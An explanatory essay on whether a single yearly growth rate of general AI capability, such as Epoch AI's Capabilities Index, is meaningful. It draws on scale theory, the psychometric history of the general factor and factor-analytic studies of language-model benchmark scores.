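# Whether a single yearly growth rate of general AI capability is meaningful

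## What a yearly growth rate of AI capability asserts

A composite index of AI capability combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, so people can compare models from different makers and years. A yearly growth rate of general AI capability usually means the slope of the line that plots the best score on such an index against time.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026 it reported that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the company OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year. On 9 November 2026 another company, Anthropic, released Claude Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later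 Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for the model. The September trend line, extended to that week, gave 168. The model's score was at the very top of the range that Epoch AI had given a 90% chance of containing the next record.

Some readers interpret the index very broadly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced it in a talk as "a graph that tries to represent all of AI progress". Whether growth of 14 points a year can be read that way depends first on what the points are based on.

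### From benchmark scores to one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage solved. WinoGrande consists of short sentences with a gap that a person can fill by common sense, and FrontierMath consists of mathematics problems in tiers of rising difficulty. Each benchmark covers a limited range of ability, and good models now move through that range quickly. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, solved 5% of the hardest FrontierMath tier, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, solved 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The best score is now 100%, so that tier can no longer measure improvement in the best models.

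The same trouble occurs at the bottom. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much the more capable, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out. Their paper, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is the founding paper of the ECI. It sets out a way to stitch many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale. They began with 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of all the possible pairings of a model with a benchmark. To fill the gaps they assumed that every score follows one equation:

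score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the capability at which a model should score 0.5. The factor α is the benchmark's discrimination, or slope, and a larger α means that scores rise more steeply as capability grows. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A curve used to convert the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score is called a link function.

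On a benchmark with α = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of σ(0), or 50%. The expected score rises to 73% when capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three. The first unit adds 23 percentage points, the second 15 and the third only 7, so equal increases in capability produce unequal increases in the score. On a benchmark with α = 2, the expected score reaches 88% when capability is only one unit above the difficulty.

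Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so a computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, for all models and benchmarks at once. This places models on one scale even if they took different sets of tests. Suppose that α = 1 for an easy benchmark and a hard one, and that an older model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. The model is then one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. A newer model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 73%. That places it one unit above the hard benchmark, three units above the easy one and two units above the older model. Real scores are never this consistent, so the fitted values match them only approximately.

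The scores don't determine where the scale begins or how large a unit is, so someone has to choose both. C and D enter the equation only as a difference, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does halving them all while doubling every α. Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. One unit on the founding paper's scale is about 24 ECI points, so the paper's estimated growth rate of 0.55 units a year would be about 13 points a year on the published index.

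The growth rate comes from the frontier, the best score that any model has reached by a given date. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, and a separate line through 10 record-setters among the other models. Individual scores are uncertain. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, a record holder in April 2026, runs from 159 to 165, which is about five months of growth. Epoch AI also re-estimates all the scores as results come in, so old scores change. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in the data of 1 September 2026 and 152 on Epoch AI's later page for the model. The slope is steadier than any single score because it draws on many models over almost two years.

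### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The type of scale determines whether 14 points a year can meaningfully be expressed as a percentage, as growth in a wage or a population can.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. The finishing places in a race are the same whether the winner beat the runner-up by a tenth of a second or by a minute. Similarly, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 2nd of 148 models at its release and ranks 61st of 240 on Epoch AI's page, but those ranks alone don't show how much better the newer models are.

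An interval scale puts values in order, with equal steps between them. Gregory Lewis uses the example of degrees Celsius in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), an essay on measuring AI. Going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because 0°C is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, where there is none of the quantity. Mass, duration and temperature in kelvins are measured on ratio scales, so "twice as much" has a definite meaning for them.

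A scale's type can also depend on whether it is used to measure what it counts or what people want to know. Lewis gives the example of a maths test on which one person gets six out of ten answers right and another gets four. The first person has 50% more correct answers, but hardly anyone would conclude that they are 50% better at maths.

A percentage change is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. Changing the zero and unit of an interval scale replaces every value x with ax + b, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The percentage change, (x₂ − x₁)/x₁, then becomes a(x₂ − x₁)/(ax₁ + b), which depends on the arbitrary b. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is a rise of 100% in Celsius, 36% in Fahrenheit and 3.5% in kelvins. Only the kelvin figure gives the proportional change in temperature, because zero kelvins is absolute zero.

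The ECI also has an arbitrary zero, as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 illustrates. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. In its data, Epoch AI assigns the fixed value of 130 to the June version.

| Step to GPT-5 from | On the published ECI | In the founding paper's units |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130 to 150 (+15%) | 1.81 to 2.65 (+46%) |
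| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 134.3 to 150 (+12%) | 1.97 to 2.65 (+35%) |

Under the same equation, the same two models can be 15% or 46% apart, and neither figure is more correct. If Epoch AI had set the June model's score at 1 and GPT-5's at 21, they would still be 20 points apart, but the "growth" would be 2,000%. A claim such as "AI capability grew by 10% this year" is therefore meaningless when the 10% comes from this index.

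Comparisons between differences are more meaningful, because dividing one difference by another cancels both a and b. Claude 2, from July 2023, scores 119.5 on the published index and 1.40 in the paper. The step from the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is 1.9 times as large as the step from Claude 2 to that Sonnet on the published index, and 2.0 times as large on the paper's scale. Rounding and newer data are enough to explain the small discrepancy. Epoch AI likewise writes in its notes on the index that "absolute slope values are meaningless", but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. The number 14 is therefore uninformative alone, but if the index really is an interval scale, it is informative that 14 is more than twice 6 and that 14 points are seven tenths of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

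Other measures of AI do have a true zero. The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Hours can double, so a percentage growth rate is meaningful for the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in ECI points corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon. Working out how fast capability itself grows still requires deciding which of the two measures, if either, is linear in capability.

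### The argument behind the claim

People rely heavily on the slope. Ho and colleagues extended theirs by three years, to October 2028, and forecast a further rise of about 1.65 units, or three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They also proposed using the index to detect a sudden acceleration, such as might follow if AI systems took over AI research. Both uses treat "general capability grew by X this year" as a statement about the models, not just about a fitted curve. Five premises have to hold, at least approximately, for that to be justified. The following sections test them in this order.

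1. Benchmark scores reflect one dimension. Models must differ mainly along a single line, so that one number per model predicts most of its scores. Ho and colleagues adopted this as a simplification and write that it is "of course not the case" that one number captures capability cleanly. How close it comes is an empirical matter. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 166 on the whole index, 170 on its mathematics benchmarks and 164 on those for software engineering, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

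2. It is the same dimension in both years. As old benchmarks fill up, new ones take over the work of telling the best models apart. Subtracting the 2024 score from the 2026 score yields an amount of growth only if the earlier and the later benchmarks measure the same ability. Otherwise the difference mixes a change in the models with a change in the measure.

3. The units are equal. A point must stand for the same amount of capability at every height of the scale. Epoch AI holds that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that this equality comes from the choice of link function. Without equal units one could still say that the models of 2026 surpass those of 2024, though not by how much, nor whether progress had sped up.

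4. The weights behind the number are not arbitrary. Any composite index lets some benchmarks count for more than others, whether a person sets the weights or a statistical procedure does, and a different weighting may produce a different growth rate. The ECI gives more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal about a model's position. It is also not the only index on offer. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index of its own, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the median comparable model 40, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

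5. The number bears on what people care about. An employer wants to know what work a model can do, and a government may want to know what harm it could cause; benchmark scores interest them as signs of those things. The link needs evidence of its own. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, among them the two at the top of the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard that the institute sets for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Higher scores may still go with better work, and the premise requires only that they do so reliably enough for a year's rise in the index to mean something outside it.

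## The general factor and what it does not prove

The idea that many different tests can reflect one dimension comes from research on human intelligence, and so do most of the methods for checking it.

### Spearman's correlations

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He wanted to know whether children who did well at one kind of mental work also did well at others, including tasks as simple as judging which of two tones was higher. At a preparatory school for boys, he correlated the pupils' standing in four school subjects, in music and in this pitch test. A correlation lies between −1 and +1 and is positive if pupils who rank high on one measure tend to rank high on the other.

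| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold when it holds for every pair of tests in a battery (the set of tests a researcher analyses together). They have since found it across many batteries, populations and cultures.

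The correlations are also ordered. With one exception, they never rise down a column or to the right along a row. Spearman called this a hierarchy and explained it by supposing that each measure depends partly on something specific to it and partly on a shared "fundamental function (or group of functions)". If only one thing is shared, a subject that depends on it heavily, such as classics, will correlate strongly with everything else. Spearman left open what the shared thing was, and his phrase "or group of functions" allowed that it might be more than one thing, which later researchers disputed.

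### Extracting one dimension

To summarise such a table in one dimension, researchers usually first standardise the scores by subtracting each test's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every test then has a mean of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. The researchers then put the correlations between all K tests into a K × K table called the correlation matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal because each test correlates perfectly with itself.

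The first principal component is the weighted sum of the standardised scores that has the largest possible variance, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Its weights form an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, which means that multiplying them by the matrix scales them all by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue equals the variance of the corresponding weighted sum, so the first component has the largest eigenvalue. The K eigenvalues add up to K, because each test contributes a variance of 1, so the first component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by K.

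If every pair of tests correlates at the same positive value r, this takes only a line of arithmetic. Each row of the matrix contains a single 1 and K − 1 copies of r. Multiplying the matrix by a list of equal weights therefore stretches the list by 1 + (K − 1)r, which is the largest eigenvalue:

share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r)/K

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.7)/5, or 76%, of the variance, and the other four explain 6% each. For Spearman's six measures, whose average correlation is 0.61, the same formula gives 68% for the first component, as does a full calculation from the table.

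The share depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.7, two tests give 85% and twenty give 72%. Five uncorrelated tests still give 20%. A high percentage from a handful of benchmarks is therefore less impressive than the same percentage from dozens.

Standardising also removes the average level of performance. If every pupil gained ten marks in every subject, the correlation matrix would not change. A dominant first component shows that test-takers differ mainly along one dimension, but it does not show how far they have all moved along it.

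### Checking against random data

Even random data produce a largest eigenvalue, and in a small sample it can be quite large. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965, estimates how large it would be by chance. In one common version, a computer shuffles the scores within each test separately, so that one test-taker's score in maths ends up beside another's in French. This preserves each test's spread of scores but removes any real relation between tests. The computer repeats the shuffle thousands of times and records the eigenvalues. Researchers keep a component only if its eigenvalue in the real data exceeds, say, 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues in the shuffled data.

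Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this check to nine AI models scored on six benchmarks. One shuffled dataset in twenty had a first eigenvalue above 2.91, or 48% of the variance, so a first component that explains nearly half of the variance could be pure noise in a sample of that size. The real first eigenvalue was 3.73, so the first component passed. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, below the shuffled data's threshold of 1.92, so the second component failed, though an older rule that keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1 would have kept it.

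Passing the check means only that the tests are related more strongly than they would be by chance. Parallel analysis can't show why they are related, and it doesn't always find the right number of dimensions.

### Components, factors and four kinds of model

People often use "first principal component" and "general factor" interchangeably, but they rest on different calculations. A principal component is a weighted sum of the scores themselves, including whatever is peculiar to each test and any errors of measurement. Factor analysis instead starts from a model of where the scores come from. In the simplest version, a test-taker's standardised score on test j is

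zⱼ = λⱼF + uⱼ

F is the factor, which nobody observes directly. The loading λⱼ measures how strongly scores on test j move with the factor, and uⱼ is the part of the score specific to that test. The model implies that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, λⱼλₖ. In a one-factor analysis of Spearman's table, the loadings are 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music. Their product is 0.62, close to the actual correlation of 0.63.

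The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. This share averages 63% across Spearman's six measures. The first component's average is higher, at 68%, because it also includes some of the variance peculiar to each test. In the example of five tests that all correlate at 0.7, the factor accounts for 70% of the variance and the component for 76%.

A single factor is only one possible structure. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) fitted several structures to the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. They judged the fit partly by the Tucker–Lewis index, requiring a value of at least 0.95.

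| Type of model | Assumed structure | Result for the 591 models |
|---|---|---|
| Single factor | One factor affects every test | Poor fit (0.81) |
| Correlated factors | Several factors, which may correlate with each other | With two factors, poor fit (0.87); the factors correlated at 0.78 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor affects the tests only through narrower factors | No usable solution: some variances came out negative, which is impossible |
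| Bifactor | A general factor affects every test directly, and separate group factors add to it | Acceptable fit (0.98) |

In the bifactor model, the group factor covered the knowledge and reading tests. The model fits well partly because Ilić and Gignac also allowed three pairs of very similar tests to be related beyond what the factors explained. They added the link for one of these pairs later, based on the fit statistics.

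Parallel analysis of the same data had suggested a single dimension, yet the single-factor model fitted badly. These results are compatible because one dimension can dominate a battery of tests while some groups of tests also share weaker factors. The equation behind the ECI has the single-factor form, since capability is the only property of a model that affects its expected scores. It can predict most scores well and still miss the weaker factors.

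### Thomson's dice

Even if a battery of tests passes every statistical check for a general factor, that does not prove that one general ability causes the scores. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed this with dice.

If someone throws a number of dice and then rethrows half of them, the two totals correlate at 0.5 over many repetitions, because they have half their dice in common. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used shared dice to imitate a school class taking ten tests. Each imaginary boy's results came from 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards more than one but at most five. Test d, for example, was the sum of 20 dice and test e the sum of 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

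Thomson and his students threw the dice for 36 boys, 5,220 dice in all, and applied Spearman's criterion, which should equal 1 if there is a general factor. The result was 1.04, although nothing was common to all ten tests. Thomson calculated that even a thousand subjects would not have been enough to tell his arrangement from one with a real general factor.

He had chosen the overlaps deliberately, so critics could object that real tests were unlikely to overlap so conveniently. In later versions he chose them at random. Suppose that the mind contains 100 elementary processes, all equally variable and independent of one another. Each test draws on a random 50 of them, and the score is the sum of their strengths. Each of the first test's 50 processes has an even chance of being among the second test's, so the two tests share 25 on average. The expected correlation is 25/50, or 0.5. Nearly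 all pairs of tests share between 20 and 30 processes, so their correlations fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

With ten such tests, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55%, of the variance under the share formula. The figure in human intelligence testing is typically 40–60%. Yet each process has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being used in all ten tests, so usually none of the 100 processes is common to all of them.

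Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson put general ability into the model at the start. If two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of the processes, their expected correlation is √(p₁p₂). A general factor on which the tests load at √p₁ and √p₂ gives the same correlation. In the example, each test correlates at √0.5, or 0.71, with the sum of all 100 processes, so the sum behaves like a general factor. Tredoux concludes that the processes are general ability cut into pieces, since the model lets any of them contribute to any test. He adds that a problem with several dependent steps needs something to coordinate them, which a sum leaves out.

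The algebra is right, and it shows why correlations can't tell us which model is correct. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) found the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they give very different accounts of how the brain works. They do predict different effects from an intervention. Suppose training adds one point to each of the 50 processes behind test A. The score on test A rises by 50 points, and the score on another test rises by about 25, depending on how many of those processes it shares. If a single ability caused all the scores, raising that ability would raise every score in proportion to the test's loading, and training couldn't raise test A's share of it alone.

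Thomson argued that Spearman's calculations could not distinguish general ability from overlapping causes. He did not claim to have refuted general ability, and he explicitly warned against calling it a fiction.

### Mutualism and process overlap

Two newer theories also explain the positive manifold without a single cause. In mutualism, which the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, separate abilities become correlated because growth in one promotes growth in others. A summary on the Lifeboat Foundation's website describes the growth of each ability as partly autonomous and partly dependent on growth in the others. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary can learn more from a lesson in reasoning, and better reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean.

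A small example shows how strong the effect can be. Let two abilities have limits K₁ and K₂ that vary equally across people and are completely unrelated. Each ability ends up at its own limit plus 0.3 times the final level of the other:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.3x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.3x₁

In the solution to these equations, x₁ is proportional to K₁ + 0.3K₂, and x₂ to K₂ + 0.3K₁. The two final levels therefore correlate at 2 × 0.3/(1 + 0.3²), or 0.55, even though the starting points were uncorrelated.

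Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model, but the overlap in it is not random. Each test draws on processes specific to its content, such as handling words or shapes, and on executive processes that many tests require, such as keeping information in mind and controlling attention. A weak executive process can act as a bottleneck that makes a person fail both a verbal problem, despite excellent verbal skills, and a spatial one. Tests correlate because they share these bottlenecks, but there are several of them, and no single one is general intelligence.

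### The case for a causal general ability

The letter g has stood for the general factor since Spearman. Krakauer separates "psychometric g", the statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes it. In Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap theory, a form of psychometric g exists but psychological g does not.

Serious evidence suggests that the general factor in human intelligence does not depend on which tests are chosen. Researchers have extracted general factors from test batteries that others had built independently from different tests, and found correlations above 0.95 between them. The general factor also predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. The journal article *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that human abilities form a hierarchy with general intelligence at the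 top, though it adds that specific abilities improve long-term forecasts of people's lives.

This evidence is strong against the view that g is a mere artefact, but weaker against Thomson's account. In the model with 100 processes, the total scores on two separate batteries of 20 tests each would correlate at about 0.95, because each total draws on nearly the whole pool. The total would also predict success in a job that drew on many of the same processes. A summary can be stable and useful without being a cause. For example, a country's average income predicts a good deal about its schools and hospitals, though it only summarises individual incomes.

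For a growth rate, the distinction is whether we can expect improvement on the tested tasks to extend to others. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) make a similar distinction for AI in *On the Measure of a Model*. They define a model's "generality" as its expected performance over some distribution of tasks, which is an average. "Realism" adds the assumption that performance comes from a hidden property, intelligence, which the model applies to each task. They argue that evaluation needs only generality. That is reasonable for comparing models on a given range of tasks. But a claim about general capability usually implies the same growth on other kinds of tasks, and an average over one range gives no reason to expect that.

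### Deep and contingent worlds

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two possible reasons why a single dimension captures so much of the variation in AI benchmark scores.

In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each needs completely different work to improve. Developers do all of this work at once because customers want models that can do many things.

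AI has produced both narrow and general systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word in text from the web, yet they overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

A simple calculation shows why benchmark scores look alike in both worlds. In the deep world, suppose a model's capability accounts for 70% of the variance in each of five benchmarks, and the remaining 30% is specific to each benchmark. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.7, and the first component accounts for 76% of the variance. In the contingent world, suppose there are five unrelated skills. Developers differ in how much money, data and talent they have, and each spreads its resources evenly over the five. If resources account for 70% of the variance in each skill, the correlations are again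 0.7 and the first component again accounts for 76%. Time can have the same effect, since later models usually benefit from more work on every skill. The general factor in this world is statistically real, but it measures how much developers have invested overall in the skills that benchmarks test.

The two worlds differ on a sixth task that no developer has worked on. In the deep world, a model that has gained on the five benchmarks should also gain on the sixth task, roughly in proportion to how much that task depends on the common ability. In the contingent world, there is no reason to expect a gain. So growth of 14 ECI points a year would be a forecast for untested tasks in the deep world, but only a record of progress on the tasks developers chose to pursue in the contingent one.

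Whether growth will continue also depends on which world it is. In the deep world, one improvement raises performance on every task, though improving a single common ability may also be very expensive. In the contingent world, Burnham writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." If investment fell by half, a developer in that world would have to drop some skills or improve all of them more slowly. Burnham still expects broad improvement to continue there for as long as growth and investment let developers pay for it. Developers have the resources to train on an enormous range of tasks, and he doubts there is any limit in principle to how many they could cover.

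The truth may well lie between these extremes. Thomson's processes and mutualism both produce partial transfer, where work on one skill helps some others and has no effect on the rest. For AI, the useful quantity would then be how much of an improvement carries over to tasks of a given kind, and the size of the first component doesn't measure that.

Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent view. Besides the dominant dimension, his component analysis found a small second one on which Anthropic's models stand out, which fits the company's focus on coding over advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. That spending would be strange if any improvement to a model improved its performance on every task. Even this isn't decisive, because training in such environments might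 generalise very well.

A better test would be a benchmark that measures something unusual, with tasks that were not in any model's training data. If its scores still correlated with general capability, that would be evidence for the deep world. Burnham sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what developers train their models on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks also attract attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known ones may be an unrepresentative sample of the tasks that are difficult for models.

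## Evidence for one dominant dimension in AI benchmark scores

The first premise behind a growth rate can hold in both the deep and the contingent world, because it requires only that models differ mainly along one dimension. Researchers could not check it until there were enough language models to treat as a sample of test-takers, so the main studies date from 2023 onwards. Their headline results seem to disagree, with some reporting one factor and others reporting three or eight.

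### The first studies

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. The models ranged from under half a billion to 530 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. A procedure that trades off fit against simplicity pointed to three factors, which together explained 82% of the variance:

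- comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage (33%)
- language modelling, meaning the prediction of the next piece of text (31%)
- reasoning, such as solving mathematical word problems (17%)

The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.61, which Burnell and colleagues had expected because the sample included so few AI models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better on small samples and again found three factors with the same interpretation.

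They concluded that language model capabilities "are not monolithic". Their best evidence is that the three factors relate differently to how developers built the models. Larger models did better on all three, but models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50).

Even this battery has a dominant dimension. An equally weighted sum of the 27 standardised scores captures (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance. The first principal component is the weighted sum that captures the most variance, so it must capture at least 58%.

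Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and language. The models were all base models, which are trained to predict text but not instruction-tuned. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted these three components as general capability, reasoning and programming. Within each family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

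They also used the components to predict how well models would work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. They accurately predicted the performance of the much stronger GPT-4 from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming ability drove the result, so a component that explains little of the overall variance can still matter a lot for a particular kind of work.

Ilić and Gignac fitted a bifactor model to the scores of 591 AI models on 12 tests. They estimated that the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, which they compare with 40–50% in people. The average correlation between tests was also higher, at 0.73 compared with 0.45–0.50 for people.

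Part of that gap comes from the tests. Many have hundreds or thousands of questions, and a model doesn't get tired, so its scores contain little random error. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, memory or speed. Its three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test counted three times. Near-copies among the models could also have inflated the correlations, so Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of the 3,862 models they started with. Less strict selections gave similar results.

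They called the factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or achievement (expertise acquired in training). Gignac had argued in earlier work that the evidence for achievement was stronger. If that is right, a higher general score means that a model has learned more of what the tests cover, and is weaker evidence of how it would do on tasks unlike its training.

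### Newer models and broader tests

Epoch AI's component analysis used the scores behind the ECI, which at the time combined 39 benchmarks. These included agentic tasks, video, and computer games, which the early studies lacked. The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the largest were close together, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Ho and colleagues note that this component corresponds roughly to the capability score in their method.

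The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights on two vision benchmarks and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, including GPT-5. Burnham, who did the analysis, named the component "Claudiness". He concluded that benchmark scores are not just general capability plus noise, even if that is a good approximation.

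The way missing scores were filled in is another reason for caution. Burnham kept only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. He estimated the remaining missing scores from the five most similar models, giving closer ones more weight. A model that is strong overall tends to be assigned scores like those of other strong models, so this procedure may exaggerate the dominant dimension and hide real exceptions.

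In two 2026 studies of narrower sets of benchmarks, one dimension explained a larger share of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to Artificial Analysis data for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

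*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first principal component explains 79.4% of the variance in benchmark scores across a snapshot of frontier models. Its eigenvalue of 9.53, which implies 12 benchmarks, is well above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. Replacing the scores with ranks or applying the inverse logistic function to them raised the share further, so the dominance of one dimension doesn't depend on measuring performance in percentage points. Krakauer also found that all correlations between benchmarks were positive in a smaller collection.

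Epoch AI's share is much lower because the scores in its collection are less correlated, probably as a result of more varied tasks. A share of 79.4% on 12 benchmarks implies a typical correlation of about 0.78, while a share of one half on 39 benchmarks implies only about 0.5. The number of benchmarks can't explain the gap, since the first component's share would still be 78% if all 39 benchmarks correlated as strongly as the 12.

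Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a grid of shapes, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. With at most ten models, this figure is very uncertain, and the true correlation could be as high as 0.7. The low estimate fits Epoch AI's second component, which also separates vision from other abilities.

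Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extracted the most factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, they tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including general language understanding, reading long documents, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number partly by the older, more lenient rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

The eight factors were nevertheless stable when Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random. Each factor stayed within 14 degrees of its original direction, where 0 degrees means no change and 90 degrees means no relation. They also estimated the factors from 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average squared error was 0.32–0.42 for the newer models, compared with 0.10 for the older ones. They interpret the larger error as movement within the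 same set of skills, but it could also mean that the skills themselves were changing.

### Thousands of models, question by question

All these studies start from a model's total score on each benchmark or task. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, went down to the individual questions. Their data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ranked open models that people submitted. They used 4,287 models submitted by March 2025 and the leaderboard's six benchmarks:

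- MMLU-Pro: academic knowledge
- GPQA: graduate-level science
- MATH Level 5: difficult school mathematics
- BBH: a mixture of hard reasoning tasks
- MuSR: reasoning that combines many pieces of information
- IFEval: following exact instructions

The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions, too many for one factor analysis. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random sample of questions from each benchmark, fitted six possible structures to the answers, and repeated this 400 times.

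They judged each structure by its comparative fit index and by how well it predicted answers they had held back. The index measures how much better a structure reproduces the correlations between questions than a model in which all the questions are unrelated, and 0.95 is the usual standard for a good fit. The accuracy in the table is the chance that a structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

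| Structure | Assumption | Fit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Single factor | One ability explains everything the questions share | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Hierarchical | A general ability acts through one ability per benchmark | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Correlated factors | Each benchmark measures its own ability, and these are related | 0.76 | 0.55 |
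| Bifactor | A general ability affects every question, alongside an unrelated specific ability for each benchmark | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the specific abilities may be related | 0.86 | 0.58 |

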